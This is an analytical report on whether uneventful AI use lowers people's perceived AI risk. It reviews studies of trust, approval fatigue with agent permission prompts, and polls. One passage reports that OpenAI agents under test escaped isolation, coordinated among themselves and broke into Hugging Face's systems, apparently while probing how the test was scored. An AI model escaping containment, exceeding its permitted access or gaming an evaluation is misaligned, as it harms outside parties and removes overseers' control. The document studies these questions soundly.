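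Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb and an operator checks 1,000 bags a day. The operator would see a bomb, on average, about once in 1,000 working days. If the software adds a weapon to one image in 200, the operator sees about five a day and learns each time whether they caught it. Threats are then far more frequent in the operator's experience than in reality. The planted threats are not meant to improve the operator's estimate of how many passengers carry bombs, and they could make it less accurate.

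Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar approach with volunteers in 2007. Short periods of common targets, with feedback after each search, helped people keep looking carefully when targets became rare again. This suggests that planted events can change people's behavior, although laboratory volunteers face fewer distractions than airport staff.

Fire and evacuation drills also give people practice without a disaster, but participants usually know they are in a drill. They may learn where the exits are without becoming more worried about fire or better at judging how likely one is. None of the experiments on gambles, plots or villages tested drills, so applying their results to drills would be an extrapolation. If false alarms are frequent, people may also start treating every alarm as a drill, for the same reason that a long run of safe outcomes makes them neglect a rare loss.

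Planting a rare event requires a harmless copy that is realistic enough to be useful practice. A picture of a weapon works because the operator's job is to recognise a picture. A disaster that has never happened is much harder to copy, since nobody knows what its first signs would look like.

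## What repeated use does to people's view of AI risk

People who use AI gain experience of it as a side effect, rather than through drills or simulators designed to give them experience of a danger. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that around a quarter of surveyed adults in the United States and over half in the United Kingdom say they use AI every day. If these users respond to uneventful use as laboratory participants respond to a button that has not yet produced a loss, they may come to act as if AI could not cause a disaster. This is an extrapolation, and its plausibility depends on which risk they experience through use.

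### What the laboratory findings predict

Chatbots make mistakes fairly often, and users can notice many of them. If 1 answer in 20 is wrong and users always recognise the errors, 64% of them will have seen at least one after 20 questions, so few will stay unaware of the problem for long. The experiments on gambles suggest that these users will estimate the error rate fairly well, but will decide whether to rely on the next answer based on only a handful of past ones. Some who get several bad answers early will give up on chatbots and never find out how good later answers would have been.

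An AI agent carries out tasks, for example by running commands on the user's computer. It could delete a company's data, but most tasks end without such a loss. If a loss happened in 1 session in 1,000, 47% of people would not have seen one after 750 sessions. The laboratory findings predict that these people will supervise the agent less closely than they would if they had only read a description of the risk. People who do suffer a loss should become more careful, but not for long if they keep using the agent and it usually works. A warning should also have more effect before people start using the agent than after hundreds of safe sessions.

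People do not experience a society-wide catastrophe through ordinary use of AI. Those who judged the risk from experience alone would ignore it only if they treated each use as an occasion on which the catastrophe could have happened, and they may not. For example, someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus has no reason to treat a correct soup recipe from AI as evidence about that risk.

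If people do generalise from everyday use, it isn't clear whether they would worry more or less. A chatbot that makes silly mistakes may seem too incompetent to be dangerous, or too unreliable to be put in charge of anything important. A chatbot that keeps improving may reassure one user and alarm another. The gamble experiments can't settle this, because participants chose between buttons, which have no abilities to judge. People's stated estimates and their precautions could also change independently, as they did when students overestimated a rare loss and gambled anyway.

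### After a visible mistake

The best-controlled evidence concerns mistakes that users can see. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, recruited 364 people online. Each played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and viewed 14 images that a simulated AI system had classified. The system made at most one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The researchers randomly varied the setting, whether the mistake was severe or minor, and whether it came on the first image, the last image, a random image or not at all. This gave 16 conditions with about 23 people in each. Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

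Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. In the military setting, a severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with the matching group that saw no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive more when the stakes are lower, but with so few people in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a real drop in the social media setting. The combined effect of timing and severity was also not significant when they left out the groups that saw no mistake.

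The result fits the laboratory finding that safe outcomes after a loss make people less cautious. One participant, who saw a mistake on the first image and then 13 correct classifications, ended up calling the system a "surprisingly really good AI tool". Another, who saw the same sequence, thought the later successes meant nothing because the system could still make substantial mistakes. Freel and colleagues cite two earlier robot studies with conflicting results on timing. In one, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and in the other, severe errors at the beginning did.

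The experiment took about 14 minutes, and participants rated their trust only once, so it does not show how people's views change over months of use. *Tailored to you* followed people through several sessions with a chatbot. In every condition, they came to see it as more competent and useful, and reported feeling closer to it.

Older research found the opposite. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, in which trust in AI systems without a robot body started high and fell as people used them, possibly because people had expected too much. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, which may explain the difference. Trust may rise when a system does better than people expect and fall when it does worse, and neither change would necessarily be a bias.

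Experience may also help people tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch from their own answer to one suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, people with previous AI experience switched to it 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% of people without. When the suggestion was right and their own answer was wrong, the figures were 47.1% and 51.0%. The experienced group switched less in both cases, but the difference was somewhat larger when the suggestion was wrong. However, the study compared different people, and those who had chosen to use AI may already have been better at spotting its errors.

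All this assumes that users notice when something has gone wrong. Users who are harmed without realising it will remember the occasion as safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations where their beliefs, values or actions had drifted away from reality.

### Approving an agent's actions

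Some AI agents ask for permission before each action. A user who approves hundreds of actions without harm is in much the same position as a student who keeps pressing the risky button.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to code with Claude Code, its programming agent, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

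The laboratory findings predict this decline, but safe experience is only one possible cause. The testers may have been tired, or in the habit of clicking yes. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest and least careful. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake would have mattered less to them than one on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic alternative to human review, and had a commercial reason to show human reviewers doing badly.

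Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. This is weak evidence, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can still object when they often find a reason to. But they may reject a plan because they would do the work differently, without seeing any danger in it.

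Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of user behavior to compare people who had used Claude Code for different numbers of sessions. The table lists these figures beside those for the planted command, where experience means the number of requests already seen in one session.

| What people did | With less experience | With more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act without any approval | About 20% of sessions (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% of sessions (by 750 sessions) |
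| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% of turns (more experienced users) |
| Refused the planted dangerous command | About 17% of testers (early in the session) | About 5% of testers (after 50 or more requests) |

Anthropic argues from the first two rows together that experienced users supervise differently, although the first row alone suggests that users become complacent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this reading but notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist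 anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because interruptions nearly double, from 5% to 9% of turns, but 91% of turns still have none.

Interruptions probably don't measure how alert users are to danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other common cases, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Most of these interruptions steer the work, and someone who often corrects an agent's approach could still miss a command that destroys data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it read its permission requests less closely, but nobody has tested this yet.

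The rise in automatic approval has several possible causes besides a falling sense of risk:

- Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may only have needed time to find the setting they wanted all along.
- The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, which makes them unusually keen users.
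- People who lost work early may have stopped using the agent. If so, the experienced group consists largely of those whose record was good, as the hot-stove effect would predict.
- The agent improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Checking a more reliable agent less often can be sensible.

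These explanations also limit what later records can show. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a user who no longer approves each action may not have chosen to stop.

People who stop checking an agent's requests also learn less about its risks. A user who reads each request may see the agent propose something destructive and refuse it, and so learn of the danger without suffering a loss. A user who has switched the requests off finds out only if the damage is visible afterwards. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents had done. If the others noticed no harm, that is partly because they checked so little.

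### How much people notice about their own caution

Developers say they adjust their oversight to the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, found that 70.1% of survey respondents reported paying more attention when the work was important or risky, and 30.8% reported reviewing changes step by step. One interviewee said they approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

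Such answers may overstate people's care. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people used AI day to day. They could describe times when they had supervised it less, but often hadn't recognised the lapse as it happened. The researchers then recorded the actions, gaze and physiological signals of 36 people doing programming tasks, and compared interactions in which the agent was correct, silently wrong or visibly failing. Measurements like these are more useful than asking people whether they are vigilant, because people can't report lapses they haven't noticed.

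People may also hand over more of a decision to AI than they realise. In a randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent favoured an option that the researchers had picked at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Because the option was picked at random, the analysts can't simply have been following an agent that knew better. The trial shows strong deference, but not that deference grows with experience or that the analysts thought AI was safe.

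### Failures that people have lived through

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) connects people's own experience of AI agents with the description–experience gap. Participants rated various ways an agent can fail. Of the 365 ratings, 187 were of failures the participant had experienced, 114 were of failures they found plausible but had not experienced, and 64 were of failures they found implausible.

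Participants rated failures they had experienced as less severe than those they had not, and were more willing to delegate to an agent in future when they had experienced the failure. After adjustment for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, willingness was 0.87 points lower for failures they found plausible but had not experienced, and 0.98 points lower for failures they found implausible, than for failures they had experienced. *Babysitting AI Agents* likens this pattern to the gap found in the laboratory.

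This finding only loosely resembles the description–experience gap. Laboratory participants tend to neglect a rare loss they have never seen, but in this study the people who had seen a failure worried less about it. They may have learned that the failure was easy to fix, and they did rate the failures they had experienced as easier to notice. They may also have met mild versions, while the others imagined severe ones. People who suffered a severe failure may have stopped using agents, which would have made them less likely to take part. The study compared ratings made at one time, so it can't show whether experiencing a failure changed anyone's mind.

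Even if repeated use does cause people to worry less about AI risk, that effect would be hard to extend to a catastrophe. A developer whose agent has broken a program can learn from the experience that such failures are tolerable, which is impossible with human extinction because nobody would survive it.

### Everyday trust and catastrophic risk

People can trust a chatbot's answers and still believe that AI might cause a disaster. They may trust the current product but not its successors, or trust the company that makes it but not governments or criminals who use similar technology. Similarly, a bank customer can expect the cash machine to work tomorrow and still worry about a financial crisis.

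*Safety Nudges* (2026), an experiment on warnings, suggests that people's judgements about particular answers and about AI in general change separately. People who saw risk warnings while using a chatbot became more cautious and thought its answers less likely to be correct, but their overall trust in AI stayed largely the same. When the researchers later asked 45 participants about chatbot conversations without the warnings, 27 described greater caution or lower trust, 13 had kept their earlier attitude and 5 reported no lasting change. These later answers are self-reports, and overall trust in AI is not a judgement about catastrophe. Still, if a direct warning about answers barely changes people's general view of AI, a run of good answers may not change it much.

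The studies of agents differ again by measuring whether developers read commands before approving them. This doesn't reveal what developers think about the long-term dangers of AI, because they may approve a command unread when they are tired, or read every command only to protect a week's work.

### Surveys and their rival explanations

Surveys measure views of broad AI risks more directly, but they usually compare different people at one time. If frequent users are less worried than others, having used AI without harm is one of at least four possible explanations.

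Worried people may avoid AI in the first place. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which analyzes surveys from 2023 and 2024, combines answers about AI's consequences for society into an index of perceived risk and uses it to help predict who uses generative AI at least once a week. About 17% of respondents did. If worry reduces use, a survey would find that users are less worried than non-users even if using AI never changed anyone's view.

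Users may also give lower estimates of the risk because they have learned that some fears were exaggerated, in which case the lower estimate is a correction. People whose income or career depends on AI have a reason to think well of it. Newer systems may also make fewer mistakes, which would justify greater trust in their answers, though greater ability could make a catastrophe more likely.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 scenarios about AI in areas such as health care, art and warfare. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement. They also thought the scenarios more likely to come true, so low expectations of AI don't explain their lower risk ratings. Working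 with AI for years without disaster may have made the experts less worried, but there are other possible causes. People who find AI promising are more likely to become AI researchers, researchers know more about AI, and their careers depend on it. One survey can't separate these causes, and the public's higher risk ratings may be more accurate.

Another survey asked 960 people in the United States about failures of generative AI, using scenarios based on publicly reported incidents. Its main purpose was to test whether the questionnaire measured awareness of risk well. Respondents read a description of an incident just before answering, so their answers mix any effect of earlier use with the effect of being reminded. Answers from a single survey also cannot show whether anyone used to be more worried.

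### A trial of the full claim

No published study appears to have tested whether uneventful use of AI lowers people's estimate of catastrophic risk, or the precautions they take against it. Some studies have followed the same people over time, but to answer other questions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed chatbot users in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. It covered general attitudes to AI and AI's perceived negative effects, but its main outcome was problematic use, similar to problem gambling. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) interviewed and surveyed Chinese painters every year. One question asked them to rate from 0 to 10 whether AI might harm artists' careers. Experience can reveal that risk, because painters can see customers disappear.

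A trial could test the claim with people who don't yet use AI agents. Ordinary chatbots would be a poor choice, since so many people already use them. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three groups for six months:

- One group would do regular office tasks without an agent.
- Another would do the same tasks with an agent that never causes serious harm.
- The last group would use the same agent, but at a randomly chosen point it would destroy part of their work, which the researchers would restore at the end.

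Random assignment would remove self-selection, and using one version of the model throughout would rule out model improvements as an explanation. The two groups with an agent would learn roughly the same amount about what it can do. If only the group with a clean record became less worried, safe experience would explain the change better than knowledge of the agent's abilities.

Participants would separately estimate the chance that the agent's next piece of work contains an error, the chance that the agent causes a serious loss within a year, and the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by a stated date. They would also estimate the chance of an unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, to show whether they had become more optimistic in general. Because a question about a rare event can itself make the event seem more likely, a random half of each group would answer only at the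 end. To measure behaviour, the researchers could let each participant divide a cash bonus between themselves, a charity that works on AI disasters and one that works on other disasters.

The trial would have to be large. If people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they also asked everyone at the start, and the first answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the last, about 200 in each group would be enough. That reduction would not apply to the half who answer only at the end.

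Smaller changes matter too. By the calculation for hidden defects, someone who starts with a 10% estimate and doesn't know how often a defect would show should lower it to about 8% after a thousand safe interactions. The same two-point fall in the estimate of a global catastrophe might be reasonable, or still too large, since office work provides so little evidence about that risk. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 1,250 people in each group, even if the analysis uses their first answers. A few extreme guesses could hide a difference that small, so the researchers should compare medians as well as averages.

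Researchers would also have to count participants in their original groups, even those who stopped using the agent. People who quit after losing their work would be the most likely to stay cautious, so leaving them out would make experience look more reassuring than it is.

If the catastrophe estimate fell among people with a clean record but not in the other two groups, that would support the claim. If those people only became more confident about the agent's work, that would count against it. No change would be harder to interpret, because six months may be too short for an effect to appear. Participants in the five-week experiment that preceded *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reported no measurable increase in dependency, so the researchers went back to them a year later.

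## Whether catastrophe scenarios and incident reports raise perceived AI risk

If uneventful use makes people less worried about an AI catastrophe, warnings and news reports might offset this effect. To do so, they would have to raise perceived risk among people who use AI often, and the increase would have to last. Most experiments have tested only whether perceived risk rises.

### Headlines about extinction

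Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, as some critics claim. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

Researchers randomly assigned participants to read either five headlines with short opening texts or no headlines. Each set of five was entirely about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in topic but not in style.

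The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 US participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the US and the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some would have appeared true by chance. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

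| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
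| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale and the rest not moving. The effect on the ten-point scale was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after the correction.

Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. These capability ratings are not judged probabilities, because someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this weakness after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effects they quote for catastrophe all concern capability, so these results do not establish that the headlines made people think a catastrophe more likely.

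The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. This finding is about individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction narratives could still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate.

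Participants answered right after reading, and no one took part in more than one study, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Hoes and Gilardi also report no comparison between people who used AI heavily and people who hardly used it, so their results support only the first step of the offsetting claim.

### Longer warnings

Reading several pages might raise perceived AI risk more than reading five headlines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another 100 people in the United States excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of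 nuclear weapons. Three people failed a reading test, leaving 97.

After reading, people thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and 37 times more probable if views of testing had changed. These figures don't measure how large the changes were.

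The question closest to catastrophe, which asked, for example, whether people might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI systems, gave an inconclusive result. The researchers used different statements before and after the reading, which adds noise, and 97 people may be too few to detect a small change. They also compared people with their own earlier answers rather than with a group that read something neutral. Like the Zurich researchers, they asked their questions in a single session and did not report results separately for heavy and light AI users.

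A live event produced the clearest change in judged probability. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave immediately before and after the event.

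Participants chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it.

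The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

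People who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from the talk, so either good reasoning or simple repetition could explain the pattern. It does not show that experience of AI protects people from being alarmed, because someone can know the arguments well without ever having used a chatbot.

The event is a poor guide to how the general public would respond. The audience chose to attend a talk about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 people there did not complete both surveys. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study. Even before he spoke, the average estimate was far above 5%, the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not mention unimpeded development.

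*Paper Summary* describes earlier experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which media items also raised awareness of extinction risk from AI. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive. Support for one drastic measure, military involvement in AI development, did not rise.

Some readers reject a scenario's premises. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert objected that a text about AI risk extrapolated from trends as carelessly as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Another said the main misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models. If that expert is right, years of harmless chatbot use provide little evidence about the systems in the warnings.

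### Knowledge and use may pull in different directions

The closest test of the offsetting claim would be a survey that asked frequent and infrequent AI users the same questions before and after a warning. Without such a survey, there are a few findings that distinguish knowing about AI from using it.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cite a study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Their own survey gave 960 Americans scenarios based on reported incidents. Most were aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as problems with how a company collected its data. People can notice the first kind by using a chatbot, but they have to learn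 about the second from descriptions.

A late-2024 poll reported by MarketingProfs also found more concern among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Of that group, 49% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 36% of all US adults. The safe-experience account would predict less concern in this group if their knowledge came mostly from safe use. But they may have learned about AI from warnings, or may simply have been more interested in the subject. Neither finding shows how a warning affects a frequent user.

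A trial could find out by adding descriptions to the randomised design for testing the effects of uneventful use. Half the people with an uneventful agent and half of those without one would read a catastrophe scenario, and the researchers would ask for estimates that day and several months later. If descriptions offset uneventful use, the scenario should keep the estimates of frequent users from falling. Comparing the scenario's effect in the two groups takes more people than measuring the effect of use alone. If answers were as spread out as before, the trial would need about 780 people in each of the four groups to detect a 5-point difference between the scenario's effects.

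### From scenarios to incidents

Campaigners have found it hard to interest people in extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Their message test had 1,063 respondents, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank where one of the co-authors works. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test measured how well a message might move people to act, and a message can raise estimates of the risk without doing that.

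A real event may make a catastrophe scenario easier to believe. Engagious (2026), a company that tests political messages, found that it needed a real example of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible to respondents. It added the story of the Hugging Face break-in to its second round of testing and says this made a real difference. The evidence is weak, because the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Respondents then mentioned *Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so the story may have worked partly by reminding them of films.

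AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of the test and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites that summer.

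The engineers who had to contain the agents experienced the incident directly, while nearly everyone else learned of it through description and lost no money or data. In the experiments with simulated villages, people were much less likely to move after seeing a neighbour's house damaged than after their own was damaged. If the same holds here, the news should have had a weaker effect than a personal loss would have, although this is a large extrapolation from a game played for points.

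The report of a break-in, unlike a scenario, is evidence that something has happened. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that developers can't reliably contain their agents, and thinks a break-in like this is five times as likely if they can't as if they can. By Bayes' rule, the news should raise the 10% to about 36%. Their estimate of the chance of human extinction should rise by less, since extinction would require much more than a failed test environment. A rise in concern after the incidents could therefore be reasonable, even if it is modest.

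### Polls before and after the incidents

Writers at The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, had predicted that public opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real. They compared AI risk with abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

Only a few pollsters asked the same question before and after July 2026. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reports that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question is about daily life, so people could have become more worried about a disaster without changing their answer.

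In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The August poll also came after the break-in became public, so the 3-point rise is not a before-and-after comparison. The rise is also small enough that, if both polls had about 1,277 respondents, as the September one did, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in eight.

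Older series give some idea of how much opinion moves without such incidents. A dash in the table means no figure is available for that year.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, US) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, US) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% | – | – |
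| AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years (Roy Morgan, Australia) | 20% | – | 25% | – |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Pew did its 2026 survey in the last week of June, about two weeks before the break-in, so its next survey could be a useful comparison. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had been improving until this year, but its last two polls are a year apart, so the change could have many causes.

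The YouGov figures show why a single trend can mislead. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The share was 43% in November and 36% a year later. Safe use may have calmed people, since millions were trying chatbots at the time, but the fall may also have come from the fading of the first wave of alarming headlines. According to YouGov, concern rose again after March 2025, although people had had more time to get used to AI. Neither the fall nor the rise can be due to the incidents of 2026, and these polls did not follow the same people.

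Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) shows that Australians had also become more likely to see AI as an extinction risk before the incidents. A rise in any country between 2025 and late 2026 might therefore continue an existing trend.

### Concern and judged probability

Polls taken after the incidents found high levels of worry about extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The difference between this and YouGov's 36% does not show that worry doubled, because YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with.

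Being concerned about a disaster is also different from thinking it is likely. *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* includes a comment on the YouGov wording that makes this point. One person may be very concerned about a 2% risk because the outcome would be terrible, while another puts the risk at 30% and tries not to think about it. A rise in concern after a break-in could therefore mean that people think a catastrophe is more likely, or that they pay more attention to a risk they consider no more likely than before.

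A poll for Politico came closer to measuring judged probability. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults between 13 and 15 September and found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Respondents still had to decide for themselves what counted as moderate, which may have meant 5% to some and 50% to others.

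No earlier poll asked Politico's questions in the same words. Android Central (2025) reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Pollsters would need to repeat that question now to learn whether the incidents changed people's answers.

The September polls followed public warnings about AI as well as the incidents. Shortly before Politico's poll, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed news of calls to slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The answers in these polls mix reactions to a real break-in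 with reactions to predictions, and a poll cannot separate the two.

It is also too early to know whether any reaction lasted. Quinnipiac published its results eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If public worry fades as fast as the reaction to disasters did in the village experiments, polls in early 2027 should look like those from June 2026.

### Inflated fears and ignored risks

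Some people object that catastrophe scenarios may make a tiny or unknown probability seem large. A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely without adding evidence, by making it easy to imagine or listing its causes one by one. The Harvard audience's average of 50% may partly reflect this. The editors of *Nature* made a related complaint in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, and called such narratives fearmongering.

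*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics point to the money that flowed into AI as extinction fears spread, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fears. The paper concedes that warnings could distract people to some extent if they are very abstract and openly play down present harms.

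The opposite worry is that people who hear no scenarios will treat a risk outside their experience as zero. The advice in *Nature*'s editorial would make sense if present harms were a good guide to future ones, but a safe record gives almost no evidence about a failure that could appear only in more capable systems. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, arguing that worse outcomes deserve consideration at lower probabilities.

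A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe and is worth taking if it cuts that chance by at least half a percentage point. If the true chance is 2%, the precaution cuts it by 1 point and people should take it. If the true chance is 0.1%, the precaution cuts it by only 0.05 points and they should not. Someone who ignores the risk would wrongly refuse the precaution in the first case, and someone convinced by a vivid scenario that the chance is 20% would wrongly take it in the second. Judging which mistake is more serious requires an independent estimate of the probability, and experts disagree about that estimate.

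### Expert estimates as a safety standard

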